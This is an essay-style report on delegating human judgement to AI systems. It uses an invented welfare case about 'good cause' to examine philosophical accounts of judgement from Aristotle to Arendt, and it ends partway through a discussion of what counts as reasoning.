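# Delegating judgement to AI systems: the limits of machine reasoning and the ethics of relying on it

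## What it means to delegate a judgement to an AI system

Delegating judgement to AI means letting an AI system settle all or part of a question that a person was supposed to settle. A teacher who has a chatbot grade essays is delegating judgement, and so is a public authority that lets software pick which contracts to end. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job and follows its advice is probably delegating judgement too. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) identifies the practice in health, law, finance, education and personal support.

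Critics object to delegating judgement to AI systems for different reasons. Some expect the system to get cases wrong, and greater accuracy would resolve their objection. Others would object even if the system judged better than any person in every case, because of what relying on it does to the people who rely on it or to the people whose cases it settles. The two kinds of objection are easy to confuse because the same critic often holds both.

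### The benefits case

An invented example helps to distinguish them. A welfare office stops a claimant's benefit after three missed appointments without "good cause", and its rule gives illness and caring for relatives as examples. One claimant missed three appointments while she was sitting with a dying neighbour who had no family, so neither example applies to her. The office runs her file through an AI system, which outputs a recommendation to stop payment.

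The rule neither covers nor excludes her. An official who treats the two examples as a complete list will stop the payment, but one who asks what they have in common (somebody was in serious need, and the claimant could not decently be elsewhere) will probably let it continue.

Lawyers call "good cause" an open-textured term, meaning that some cases clearly fall under it but it has no fixed boundary. Language models now process many such terms. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions platforms that use models to label "hate speech" and hiring managers who may use them to rank who is "qualified". The paper calls the danger ambiguity collapse, in which a term can reasonably be read in several ways but the model's output reflects only one. The recommendation in the benefits case rests on one reading of "good cause", and the official who receives it may never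 learn that there was another.

### Decision, judgement and reasoning

A *decision* settles what to do, such as whether to stop or continue a payment. Many decisions take no judgement. Counting settles whether the claimant missed three appointments, and if the rule had no exception for good cause, a spreadsheet could apply it. *Judgement* is needed when no rule settles the matter and someone has to work out what the particular case calls for. The office could try to avoid this by adding "care of neighbours" to its list. But the next claimant could have missed appointments to care for a former foster child, or for a neighbour with a cold, and someone would again have to judge whether that was good cause.

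Some authors use "judgement" in a stronger sense, which also requires the one who judges to be committed to getting the case right. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls calculation without that commitment "reckoning". Starting with the stronger sense would come close to settling by definition whether machines can judge, so it is better to begin with the weaker one.

*Reasoning* is moving from considerations to a conclusion they are meant to support. It overlaps with judgement, but an official can do one well and the other badly. He can reason flawlessly that the list names relatives, a neighbour is not a relative, and so a neighbour is not on the list, yet still judge badly because the real question was whether the list was complete. A colleague might see at once that the claimant had good cause but struggle to say why.

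### Tools, advice, delegation and deference

An official *delegates* a judgement when he lets something else settle all or part of a question. Totalling missed appointments on a calculator is not delegation, because he has decided what he wants to know and what would count as an answer, and he can check the total by hand. Asking a colleague for advice is not delegation either, as long as he weighs the colleague's view alongside other considerations.

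*Deference* is adopting a conclusion because a source gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. Delegation and deference usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. An office that lets software stop payments overnight has delegated the decision, but no official there defers to the software, because none of them forms a view about the case. A patient who takes a pharmacist's word on whether two drugs interact defers without delegating, because the question was never hers to settle.

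Asking a chatbot for advice and delegating a judgement to it can begin with the same typed sentence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which sets out criteria for spotting delegation in real conversations, therefore looks for a pattern: the user keeps asking what to do, typically three or more times in one conversation, and the model supplies specific actions instead of helping the user think the choice through. The criteria are reasonable, but they can only capture what users type, and a user could ask ten times and weigh every answer carefully, or ask once and obey. That is one reason to take seriously the advice in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that researchers should find where delegation occurs rather than assume it.

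### How three kinds of system produce an output

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI system, which lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as the kinds of output such a system can generate. Systems that fit this definition work in very different ways, and the differences matter to the claimant.

A predictive scoring system turns a case into numbers and the numbers into a score. Its developers collect past cases whose outcome they know, record the same features for each (appointments missed, months on benefit, earlier warnings) and fit a formula that comes as close as possible to the known outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common methods, the formula is

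p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where the x's are the features of the new case, the w's are the weights that the fitting produced, and p is a score between 0 and 1. Someone then chooses a threshold, say 0.8, above which the office acts. The neighbour cannot affect p unless the data include a column that records such things, and few offices would think to keep one. Nor does p measure good cause. It estimates whatever outcome the developers picked. If they picked "an official stopped the payment", then a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means that officials stopped payment in about nine out of ten files like hers. They may have been wrong to.

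A language model works on text, so the neighbour can at least affect the result if someone typed the story into the file. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) describes how the model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability distribution over the tokens that might come next. The software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until it predicts existing text well, and then usually adjust them further towards answers that people rate highly. If the office's template puts the verdict first, the model generates "stop payment" before any reasons, and then generates reasons to follow a verdict that is already in the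 text.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Developers often give the model many problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and strengthen whatever led to correct ones. The model still produces one token at a time, but the steps are now part of its input when it produces the answer. In the claimant's case, the model might write several paragraphs on the purpose of the exception before making a recommendation. Questions of good cause have no checkable answers, however, so developers who wanted to train a model on them would have to use ratings by people or by other models.

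### Four versions of the benefits case

The welfare office could use the same language model to summarise the file, recommend an outcome, draft the reasoned decision, or decide. In *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses by what people actually prompt a model to do, rather than by sector or type of task as other schemes do. For each use, he asks how much judgement the user delegates and how much epistemic control the user keeps, meaning how far the user can check and understand the knowledge on which the output rests. His case studies are automated grading in education and the termination of contracts in public administration. He argues that in both, interfaces and institutional framing can hide how much judgement people have handed over, and he concludes that defensible use must remain tool use.

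The benefits case is not one of Mühlhoff's, but his two dimensions fit it well enough:

| What the system does | Judgement the office delegates | Epistemic control the official keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the file | Which facts matter | High if he also opens the file, low if he reads only the summary |
| Recommends an outcome | What "good cause" covers, unless he works it out afresh | Depends on whether he gets the evidence along with the recommendation |
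| Drafts the reasoned decision | Part of the justification, and often the outcome too | Depends on whether he studied the file before he read the draft |
| Decides | The whole of the individual case | None at the time, some later through audit or appeal |

Even an accurate summary can mislead the official. Suppose it states that the claimant "reported no illness and no caring duties towards relatives". This is true, but it leaves out the neighbour, the only thing in the file that called for judgement. An official who reads nothing else will stop the payment and believe that he decided the matter himself. Mühlhoff treats prompts as "delegation artifacts", which show how users have divided the work between themselves and the system. An official who writes "List every reason the claimant gave for each absence, with page numbers" still has to judge those reasons himself, but one who writes "Summarise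 the facts relevant to good cause" delegates part of the judgement, because the dispute is about which facts are relevant.

An official who receives a recommendation from an AI system keeps the formal power to refuse it. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that this is too little, and that users also need support in comparing claims with evidence, requesting other interpretations and stating their reasons for accepting or rejecting an output. A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how weak the formal power can become. ProPublica investigated a tool that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the government's cost-cutting team DOGE, built to pick out the department's contracts for cancellation. The tool marked contracts as "munchable", and Lavingia passed on a list with those contracts at the top. He acknowledged flaws in the tool but stressed to ProPublica that he knew others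 would vet the list before any final decision. He also said that no contract ended without human review. Many people inside the department, though, described the process as so opaque that they could not see who made the final decisions. If so, they could not tell whether the reviewers had worked carefully.

Refusing is also harder than agreeing, because an official who departs from the recommendation will have to explain himself. *Uncopyable?*, an essay on the blog of the academic publisher De Gruyter, describes how this can lead people to count deviation as error once they treat algorithmic outputs as benchmarks.

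In the drafting version, what the official delegates depends on when he decides. If he studies the file, concludes that the claimant had no good cause and then asks for a letter saying so, he has delegated the wording and some of the reasons. If he asks for the decision and the letter together, he has delegated the judgement. He has also produced what looks like proof that he exercised it, because a claimant or a court would take a well-argued letter as a sign that someone had thought about the case. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models*, an article on administrative decisions, sets out when machine-generated reasons can meet an authority's duty to give reasons, and stresses that officials need systems they can effectively oversee. Under the criteria in *Who's in Charge?*, users who hand over formal documents that involve significant moral or political judgements are delegating,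 even if they never ask the model what to do.

When the system decides, software stops the payment and no official sees the file. Deciding does not require a better model than recommending does. Osmond and Jego point out that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, whereas a smaller, older one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. The output "Stop payment" can be a recommendation or a decision, depending on what the office has connected the model to. Whoever chose the system, wrote its instructions and settled which claimants it would handle did exercise judgement, but they judged a class of cases in advance and never considered this woman's case.

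An official can delegate much of a judgement to an AI system and still control the evidence. He could read the whole file, check every source, and adopt the recommendation anyway because the system has a better record than he does. An official can also make the judgement himself without controlling the evidence, as when he asks a model only what the courts have held about "good cause" and cannot check the answer.

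### What computers can do and what they ought to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the classic statement of the view that delegating some judgements to machines is wrong even where it works. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program that could imitate a psychotherapist, and he was shocked by how readily users confided in it. His secretary, who knew that it was a simulation, asked him to leave the room while she typed. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether their outward behaviour could pass for a human's, a proposal that *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats as a turning point in the history of the field. Weizenbaum worried that if a machine passed such a test, people would take that as permission to delegate these judgements to it.

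In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of their decisions might even be correct, but he argued that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in David Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). Elsewhere in the book he doubted that "judgment" was the right word for a computer's decision, because a process of pure logic could have only one outcome. That description fits today's language models badly. The software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same input can yield different recommendations on different runs, though it would be odd to count that randomness as judgement.

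Weizenbaum gave several arguments that computers ought not to be given certain tasks, and some of them would hold even if machines improved. The best-known is explicitly provisional. He wrote that since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom, so the argument would not apply to a wise computer. He also held that computers reach even their correct decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", an objection that would apply however much computers improved. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, tried to explain this necessity. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that because a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, its intelligence must always remain alien to ours across a certain range of human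 affairs.

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had reviewed the book harshly, and he could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what is lost in the cure. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would ruin human culture. This objection is a prediction about patients and has little to do with whether the program is wise, so a cleverer program would not obviously weaken it. He offered little support for it in his reply, mainly a comparison with surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, end up seeing everyone that way. McCarthy could fairly ask what would be left of the objection if patients recovered and did not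 come to think of themselves as objects.

### The argument in three premises

Weizenbaum's position, and a good deal of what later critics have written, fits a short argument:

1. Some decisions need a capacity that human judgement has.
2. AI systems lack that capacity.
3. It is wrong to hand such decisions to something that lacks it.

It is therefore wrong to hand those decisions to AI systems. De Gruyter's essay offers a recent version of premises 1 and 2: machines are very good at synthesising data but lack the perspective to judge relevance and consequences when formal rules no longer apply.

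The argument is valid only if "capacity" means the same thing throughout. Someone might defend premise 1 by citing the ability to notice that the neighbour matters, and premise 2 by saying that a language model does not care about her. Both claims could be true, but the conclusion would not follow, because a model that does not care about the neighbour might still produce a text that identifies her as central to the case.

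"Need" is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody can reliably get such decisions right without the capacity. Premise 1 is then partly a prediction, and a system that got the cases right without the capacity would refute it. Or it may mean that such decisions ought to come from someone who has the capacity, whatever the results. No track record could refute that, but premise 1 then already contains most of the moral claim in premise 3 and needs its own moral defence.

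Premise 3, as stated, is far from obvious. Schools with too few places sometimes draw lots, and a lottery has no capacity for judgement. Disappointed parents would have a hard time showing that the school wronged them by not using a method that involves judgement. So a procedure without judgement can be acceptable for at least some decisions, and anyone who defends premise 3 has to explain why it is unacceptable for others. Defenders have offered four grounds.

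Suppose a public office relies on an AI system to recommend whether to keep paying a claimant whose excuse is that she stayed with a dying neighbour. The plainest objection is that the decisions will be worse, and people like her will lose money they should have kept. This is the only objection that would, by definition, not apply to a machine that always judged better than people. Another is that officials who no longer weigh excuses may lose the ability to do so, and with it the ability to notice when the machine has gone wrong. Critics also argue that if the payment is wrongly stopped, the claimant may find nobody who has to answer for the mistake, because the official followed the recommendation and the engineer expected officials to check it. The remaining objection is that delegation can wrong the person the decision is about even when there is no mistake. If the system recommended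 that payment continue and the office complied, the claimant could still object that she had told the office why she stayed with her neighbour and nobody there had considered it.

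## Philosophical accounts of human judgement and its limits

The first premise of the argument against delegation is that some decisions need a capacity that human judgement has, but it does not specify which capacity. Aristotle, Immanuel Kant and Hannah Arendt each described a different one. Thomas Hobbes thought that reasoning, including a lawyer's reasoning about right and wrong, was a kind of arithmetic, so on his view a calculating machine lacks no special capacity.

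### Aristotle on perceiving the particular

The rule "Continue the payment if there was good cause" is sound, but it gives an official little help in deciding the case of the claimant who sat with her dying neighbour. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, makes the same complaint about telling a patient to take whatever the medical art prescribes. The advice is true, but the patient still does not know which medicine to take.

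Besides the rule, the official needs practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which Aristotle defines as a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". It requires knowledge of both general truths and particulars, but if a person could have only one, Aristotle would choose particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are digestible, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthy, while someone who knows that chicken is wholesome may well. Similarly, an official who has no theory of the exception but can see that sitting with a dying person falls under it is more useful than a colleague who can state the exception's purpose but never recognises an instance.

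People acquire judgement slowly. Aristotle observes that the young can be good mathematicians but are not expected to have practical wisdom, because it requires familiarity with particulars, which comes only through experience. Reasoning has to end somewhere, and a person then has to see that the situation is an instance of a general kind. Aristotle compares this last step to perceiving that a figure is a triangle.

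Nothing in this part of the account obviously rules out a machine. Computers are good at recognising triangles, and Mendon-Plasek's *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* describes how researchers in the 1950s and 1960s tried to build "learning machines" that imitated human judgement by learning from examples. Aristotle also did not reserve the term "practical wisdom" for human beings, since he reports that people apply it to animals that show foresight about their own lives.

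But Aristotle thinks good choice requires true reasoning and right desire as well as recognition. In his view, a bad man who cleverly works out how to get what he wants has only brought a great evil on himself. He also denies that someone deliberates well if they reach the right act through a false middle step. If a system recommended paying the claimant because her letter was long, and long letters had tended to accompany successful claims in past files, she would keep her money, but Aristotle would still deny that this was good deliberation.

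The case for premise 1 depends on which part of practical wisdom the critic means. Recognising particulars helps to get cases right, so hard decisions "need" it in the predictive sense. It is harder to show that they need right desire in this sense, because an official who cared nothing for claimants but had seen hundreds of such cases might recognise good cause as reliably as a kind one. Aristotle would probably answer that the uncaring official's judgement would not stay reliable, since he holds that vice destroys a person's grasp of what action is for. That is a claim about people, though, and it is unclear whether anything similar would happen to a machine.

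### Kant on applying rules

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason*, describes logic as containing the absolutely necessary rules of thinking, whatever the thinking is about. One might hope that with enough rules, of logic and of benefits law, every case would settle itself. Kant argued that this is impossible. He defined the power of judgement as the faculty of "determining whether something stands under a given rule or not", a definition that Dunn (2023), in *Reflections of Reason*, uses as the starting point for a study of Kant on practical judgement. The argument that this faculty cannot itself run on rules is a regress, and with the benefits case filled in it goes like this:

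1. A rule is general. "Continue payment if there was good cause" covers many cases and does not mention this claimant.
2. To apply the rule, someone must determine whether her case falls under it.
3. Suppose a further rule determines that: "An absence has good cause if somebody was in serious need and the claimant could not decently be elsewhere."
4. The further rule is general too, so someone must determine whether her case falls under *it*. Was the need serious, if a nurse called twice a day?
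5. A rule defining "serious need" would raise the same question again, and so would the rule after that.
6. People do manage to apply rules. So at some point they must apply one without using another rule to do it.

Kant concluded early on that there can be no rules for the application of rules. *What is orientation in judgment?* (Dunn, 2020) traces this conclusion to one of Kant's notes. In the *Critique*, Kant wrote that the regress of rules needing further rules is stopped by "a special talent that cannot be taught but only practiced". A doctor may have the concept of typhoid but fail to diagnose a patient who has it, and a lawyer may understand the difference between homicide and manslaughter but be unable to tell which one the defendant committed. Kant allowed that such people may simply lack the talent, but also that they may have had too little training through examples and practical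 work.

The regress shows that anyone who uses rules needs an ability that does not consist in having more rules, but it leaves open what that ability is. Dunn (2021), in *Subsuming ‘determining’ under ‘reflecting’*, remarks that its operations are "ultimately mysterious", since no special principle guides the ability.

Kant's sense of "judgement" is also so wide that even an easy case requires it, because someone has to recognise that a telephone call the claimant slept through was an "appointment". But if every application of a rule requires the capacity for judgement, and it is wrong to delegate such decisions to anything that lacks it, then either parking meters have that capacity or it is wrong to let them charge by the hour. A critic who wants to rest premise 1 on the regress therefore needs a way to pick out the decisions that matter.

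### Determining and reflecting judgement

Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) distinguishes two kinds of judgement. *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that *determining* judgement starts with a concept or rule and applies it to a particular, while *reflecting* judgement starts with the particular and has to find the concept. Dunn illustrates the difference with a coffee mug. Someone who has the concepts "red" and "coffee mug" makes a determining judgement when he calls an object a red coffee mug. When he first saw a coffee mug, he had no such concept, and he reached it only by reflecting on that object and presumably on others like it.

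An official who asks whether a neighbour is a "relative" is making a determining judgement. If he asks instead what the rule's two examples have in common, he is making a reflecting judgement, and he arrives at a category he did not have before the case made him look for one. He can then apply that category to the next claimant, which is again a determining judgement.

Kant scholars disagree about whether determining or reflecting judgement is more basic. Dunn says that the vast majority of commentators treat reflecting as a way of producing concepts for later use in determining judgements. He argues that reflecting is more basic, because in reflecting the power of judgement follows its own principle, while in determining it borrows one from elsewhere in the mind. If he is right, a system that only sorted files into ready-made categories would lack the core of judgement as Kant understood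 it. On the more common reading, it would lack the stage that produces the categories, which would still be a serious problem for a claimant whose file it sorted.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that neither form fits decisions about what to do, because both start from a particular that already exists, and an act that nobody has yet performed does not. Dunn replies that a possible act can serve as the particular, and he points to passages where Kant speaks of placing a possible action under a law. Whoever is right about Kant, O'Neill's distinction between judging a case and deciding what to do applies to the official's job. He can examine the past absences and classify them as having good cause, but he may still have to choose whether to pay in full at once, ask for a doctor's letter first, or add a note so that the next missed appointment does not count against her.

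### Arendt on thinking from the standpoints of others

Hannah Arendt thought that Kant's account of reflecting judgement, which he had applied mainly to beauty and to purposes in nature, contained an unwritten political philosophy. She took from it the idea of an "enlarged mentality". In her essay *Truth and Politics* (1967), she describes forming an opinion by bringing to mind the standpoints of absent people and imagining how she herself would think and feel in their place. She distinguishes this from empathy, because she does not try to become somebody else, and from tallying opinions, because she need not adopt what the others actually think. In lectures of the mid-1960s, she gave the example of looking at a slum dwelling and imagining having to live in it. Her verdict might well differ from that of the residents, because time and hopelessness might have dulled them to their condition.

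The official in the benefits case would then have several standpoints to consider. For the claimant, leaving for her appointment would have meant letting her neighbour die alone. Another claimant may have left a sick friend to keep his appointment, and may wonder why he bothered if she is excused. The colleague who runs the appointments cannot fill a slot that somebody misses without calling. The official might ask why the claimant did not telephone, a question that does not arise from her standpoint. Arendt gives him little help with weighing these standpoints, and two conscientious officials could consider the same ones and disagree.

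A language model can write out all these standpoints in seconds, and may include some that the official would have missed. If premise 1 means that good decisions depend on considering many points of view, the model looks more like an aid than a threat. Arendt would probably object that the model has no standpoint of its own, so it cannot do what she describes and think from another's position while remaining itself. She also held that a person who judges can court the agreement of others but not compel it, which presupposes that judge and audience share a world. Her view supports premise 1 as a moral claim about who ought to decide. But Arendt was writing about citizens forming opinions on public affairs, and a further argument is needed to show that a claimant is entitled to that kind of thinking from an office deciding on three missed appointments.

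### Hobbes on reason as calculation

In *Leviathan* (1651) Hobbes wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", meaning the adding and subtracting of the consequences of general names on whose meaning people have agreed. He says arithmeticians do this with numbers, while lawyers add together laws and facts to find what is right and wrong in the actions of private people. Brian Cantwell Smith uses "reckoning" for what he thinks computers do instead of judging, but Hobbes recognised no higher kind of reasoning.

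If Hobbes is right, premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, because the capacity that hard decisions need is skill in reckoning, and computers have plenty of it. But his account requires that people have already agreed on the names. Nobody in the welfare office has agreed on whether "good cause" covers neighbours, and reckoning does not help until somebody has settled that.

Hobbes argued that when people disagree about an account, they must accept some arbitrator's reason as right reason, or else come to blows or leave the matter undecided. The arbitrator's authority comes from their agreement to abide by his decision, so he does not need a faculty that they lack. In principle, two parties could agree to use a machine as arbitrator, but the claimant never made such an agreement.

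Hobbes used the word "judgement" for the ability to notice differences between things that look alike. He also listed what makes a good judge: an understanding of equity, contempt for unnecessary riches, patience in hearing the parties, and the ability to set aside fear, anger, hatred, love and compassion. A computer would meet some of these criteria automatically. Aristotle, by contrast, speaks of "good or sympathetic judgement" and says that it deals with the same particulars as practical wisdom, so he would be unlikely to count a lack of compassion as a qualification.

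### Whether the regress rules out machine judgement

A conventional program for the office might contain the instruction "if appointments missed ≥ 3 and good cause = no, stop payment". The computer needs no further rule for applying "≥", because its circuits carry out the comparison. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) mentions an even simpler design, in which every input immediately triggers an action from a list, and notes that this seems to work for toasters. So Kant's regress does not prevent machines from executing rules. It arises at "good cause = no", because somebody has to decide on that value and enter it. If the programmers replaced it with a list of conditions, people would still have to judge, both when writing the conditions and when filling in the form.

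A trained network is different because nobody writes the conditions. Schubbach (2019), in *Judging Machines*, calls deep learning networks "judging machines" and uses Kant's analysis to specify what type of judgement they can make. His argument depends on the fact that training establishes what such a network does, so nobody can explain or justify its working by pointing to a rule-based procedure laid down in advance. This removes step 3 of the regress. The developers supplied examples instead of a rule for applying "good cause", which is more or less what Kant recommended for the doctor who could not recognise typhoid.

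One could object that a network follows rules at every layer, and it does, but those rules are for multiplying and adding numbers and do not mention neighbours or payments. Brain cells also obey the laws of chemistry, and nobody infers from this that an official judges claimants by applying chemical rules. A better objection is that people chose the examples and marked the right answers, so the network only extends their judgements to new files. That may be so, and it may extend them wrongly to a file unlike any it was trained on. But a new official also learns from cases that others have decided, and he too may make a mistake in his first case involving a dying neighbour.

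Schubbach argues that a network's output requires a new form of justification, because no procedure establishes that the output is correct and the computation behind it is barely explainable. In the benefits case, an office using a conventional program could at least show the claimant which condition she had failed to meet, even if the condition was stupid. An office using a network may have nothing comparable to show her.

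Whether trained systems can pick out what matters in an unfamiliar case is a question for experiment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that legal scholars have traditionally seen the main weakness of AI in applying rules as its inability to identify features of a case that are new but intuitively relevant. It quotes one who wrote in 2020 that the way human judges reason remained "over the horizon of machine capacities". Based on its study of how language models apply rules, the paper concludes that this limit may no longer hold, and that the results tend to undercut the idea that the models have simply memorised answers. The finding does not mean that a given model would notice the neighbour. But if models have even some of this competence, the regress argument about explicit rules cannot have shown that they lack it.

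Some Kantians reject machine judgement for reasons unrelated to the regress. *Can practical reason be artificial?* argues that it cannot, because on Kant's model the typical moral subject must have moral feelings to recognise moral obligations, and computers do not feel. Others use Kant's work to design AI systems. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans used Kant's theory of the mind as the blueprint for a machine learning system that constructs a unified experience from a sequence of raw sensory input. The regress does not favour either position.

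### The "Kant test" and a reply

The philosopher Yuk Hui's *Kant Machine* (2026) moves the argument from rules to reflecting judgement and freedom. According to Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, its first part contrasts rule-based AI, which Hui traces to Descartes, with data-driven AI, which he traces to Hume, and presents Kant's account of how the mind organises experience as a middle path. Hui then proposes a "Kant test" to follow Turing's, which would test whether a machine can be moral. For Kant, this means giving the moral law to itself, and a machine could not pass just by imitating moral conversation. On Roome's account, Hui concludes that moral action requires a freedom and a reflecting judgement that resist full calculation, and that current systems sound fluent but fall short.

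Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, objects that Hui still concedes too much. Hui calls recursion, in which a system's results feed back into its next step, the "soul" of generative AI, and in Lee's reading he comes too close to equating it with reflection. Lee argues that training a model and generating text with it are very different operations, though both are recursive, and that reducing error does not explain why the error matters. A system may compare its output with a standard and revise it, he writes, but "repetition does not establish the criterion's authority". He adds that a deployed model typically does not change its parameters as it works. A model that dealt with the neighbour's case on Monday would therefore normally have learned nothing from it by Tuesday, unless somebody retrained it or gave it a record of the case.

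Lee is right that checking a draft ten times against a standard does not make the standard one's own, but it is less clear why this should matter to the welfare office. The official did not write the benefits law either, and he would be abusing his position if he replaced it with his own. If deciding about good cause required self-legislation, a conscientious civil servant would not be qualified to do it. Lee could answer that the official can ask whether the law is a good one and refuse to apply it, whereas the machine only applies a criterion that others set. That seems a fair point about moral agency, and it may matter a good deal when someone asks a chatbot what to do with her life. It matters less for "good cause", where the task is to work out what an existing exception covers.

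Kant's text gives Lee some support, since on Dunn's reading reflecting judgement follows a law that it gives itself. But it is odd to require moral freedom of anything that forms the concept of a coffee mug. *Digital Reflective Judgement* goes to the opposite extreme and argues that software is itself a form of reflecting judgement. These writers probably disagree so widely because they mean different things by "reflecting". Some mean only finding a concept for a new case, which a language model might do, while others also require a mind that can answer for the standards it uses.

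### The limits of human judgement

All these accounts describe judgement at its best. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who also helped to write some of the first AI programs, was more interested in how people decide on an ordinary working day. The standard economic model assumed a decision-maker who knows every option, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Simon argued in the 1950s that nobody has the time, information or mental capacity for this, and he called what people have instead *bounded rationality*. They decide what would be good enough, search until they find an option that meets that standard, and stop, which he called *satisficing*. An official with forty files on his desk might read each one only until he finds a defensible reason to close it. "No illness, no relatives" is such a reason, so he will stop there and not read about the neighbour.

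Simon also had a view about what Aristotle calls perception. In a 1987 article on managers, he described good judgement as "analyses frozen into habit", together with an ability to respond quickly by recognising familiar patterns. If so, the experienced official who sees at once that the claimant had good cause is drawing on a large store of earlier cases. This does not undermine the predictive version of premise 1, because decisions still need the ability and novices still lack it. But it weakens the suggestion that a machine could not have the ability, since engineers know how to build systems that store and recognise patterns. Machines are also bounded. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* points out that rules which must give a verdict for any possible input can seem trivial to people and still be harder to handle computationally.

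In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions and that people find their reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client. In one of his studies, people condemned a story about a brother and sister who slept together once, in secret and with two kinds of contraception. When the interviewer pointed out that the harms they mentioned did not occur in the story, many kept their verdict and admitted that they could not explain it. In a later experiment with Thalia Wheatley, he used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word such as "often". They then read a story containing that word, about a student who only chose topics for discussion. Some of them found fault with him but struggled to say what he had done wrong.

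The evidence is open to dispute. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many people did not believe the assurance that the brother and sister would come to no harm. These people had a reason for their verdict, even if the interviewer refused to accept it. Haidt himself allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict, and that other people's arguments can change their intuitions.

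If Haidt is broadly right, an official may take a dislike to the claimant, decide to stop the payment, and only then justify the decision by noting that the list names only relatives. His reasons follow his verdict, just as a language model's do when the template makes it state the verdict first. On this account, a critic who says that hard decisions need someone to weigh the reasons *before* deciding is describing a capacity that people have but often do not use, and cannot assume that people will use it once the machine is gone. Aristotle's version of premise 1 is less vulnerable to this objection, because he never required the explanation to come first. He would ask whether the official's quick verdict came from long experience of such cases or from prejudice, and the official may be the person least able to tell.

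Neither Simon nor Haidt refutes the moral version of premise 1. A tired official who decides too fast and finds his reasons later could still have listened to the claimant, whereas a machine may lack that capacity. Anyone who relies on this difference has to explain why a claimant should prefer an official who could have listened but didn't to a machine that decides her case correctly.

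## Whether a machine can reason: definitions and arguments

Premise 2 of the argument against delegation is that AI systems lack the capacity that hard decisions need. Reasoning is an obvious candidate for that capacity, and people who know the same systems well disagree about whether they have it. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models draw sensible conclusions across a wide range of subjects, and that once we see they do more than repeat their training data, we need little further argument to show that they can infer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but treats whether AI can reason as far from settled. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language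 and cognition, which another impressive result would not resolve if this account is right.

Whether a machine can reason is hard to settle partly because the word "reasoning" is unclear. So far, this report has used it to mean moving from considerations to a conclusion they are meant to support. That definition leaves open who must intend the considerations to support the conclusion, and what intending this involves. Writers on AI and on inference have at least four ideas of reasoning that are more specific.

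### Solving problems through intermediate steps

The least demanding definition of reasoning is solving problems through intermediate steps. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this ability can be purely behavioural. A child who does long division without knowing why the method works is reasoning in this sense.

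Before developers reward a reasoning model for correct answers, they often train it on detailed solutions that people have written, which teaches it the format of working through a problem. Kempt and Lavie cite Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they generate intermediate steps as text than when they have to answer at once.

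The steps that help a model solve a problem are not always visible to a reader, however. In work by Pfau and colleagues that Kempt and Lavie also discuss, meaningless filler tokens could replace written-out reasoning on some tasks, though the model could not do those tasks without one or the other. Some of the computation must therefore happen outside the readable text. This makes the reasoning harder to check by reading it, but it does not show that the model fails to solve problems in steps.

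The definition is broad enough that a satellite navigation system that compares thousands of routes arguably meets it too. It will not satisfy anyone who wants "reasoning" to mean something that sets people apart from ordinary software.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguishes reasoning from one thought merely causing another. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but he has not inferred anything. Someone who remembers on waking that it rained all night and concludes that the streets are full of puddles has made an inference. Boghossian explains the difference with the *taking condition*, under which a thinker infers q from p only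 if they take p to support q and draw q for that reason.

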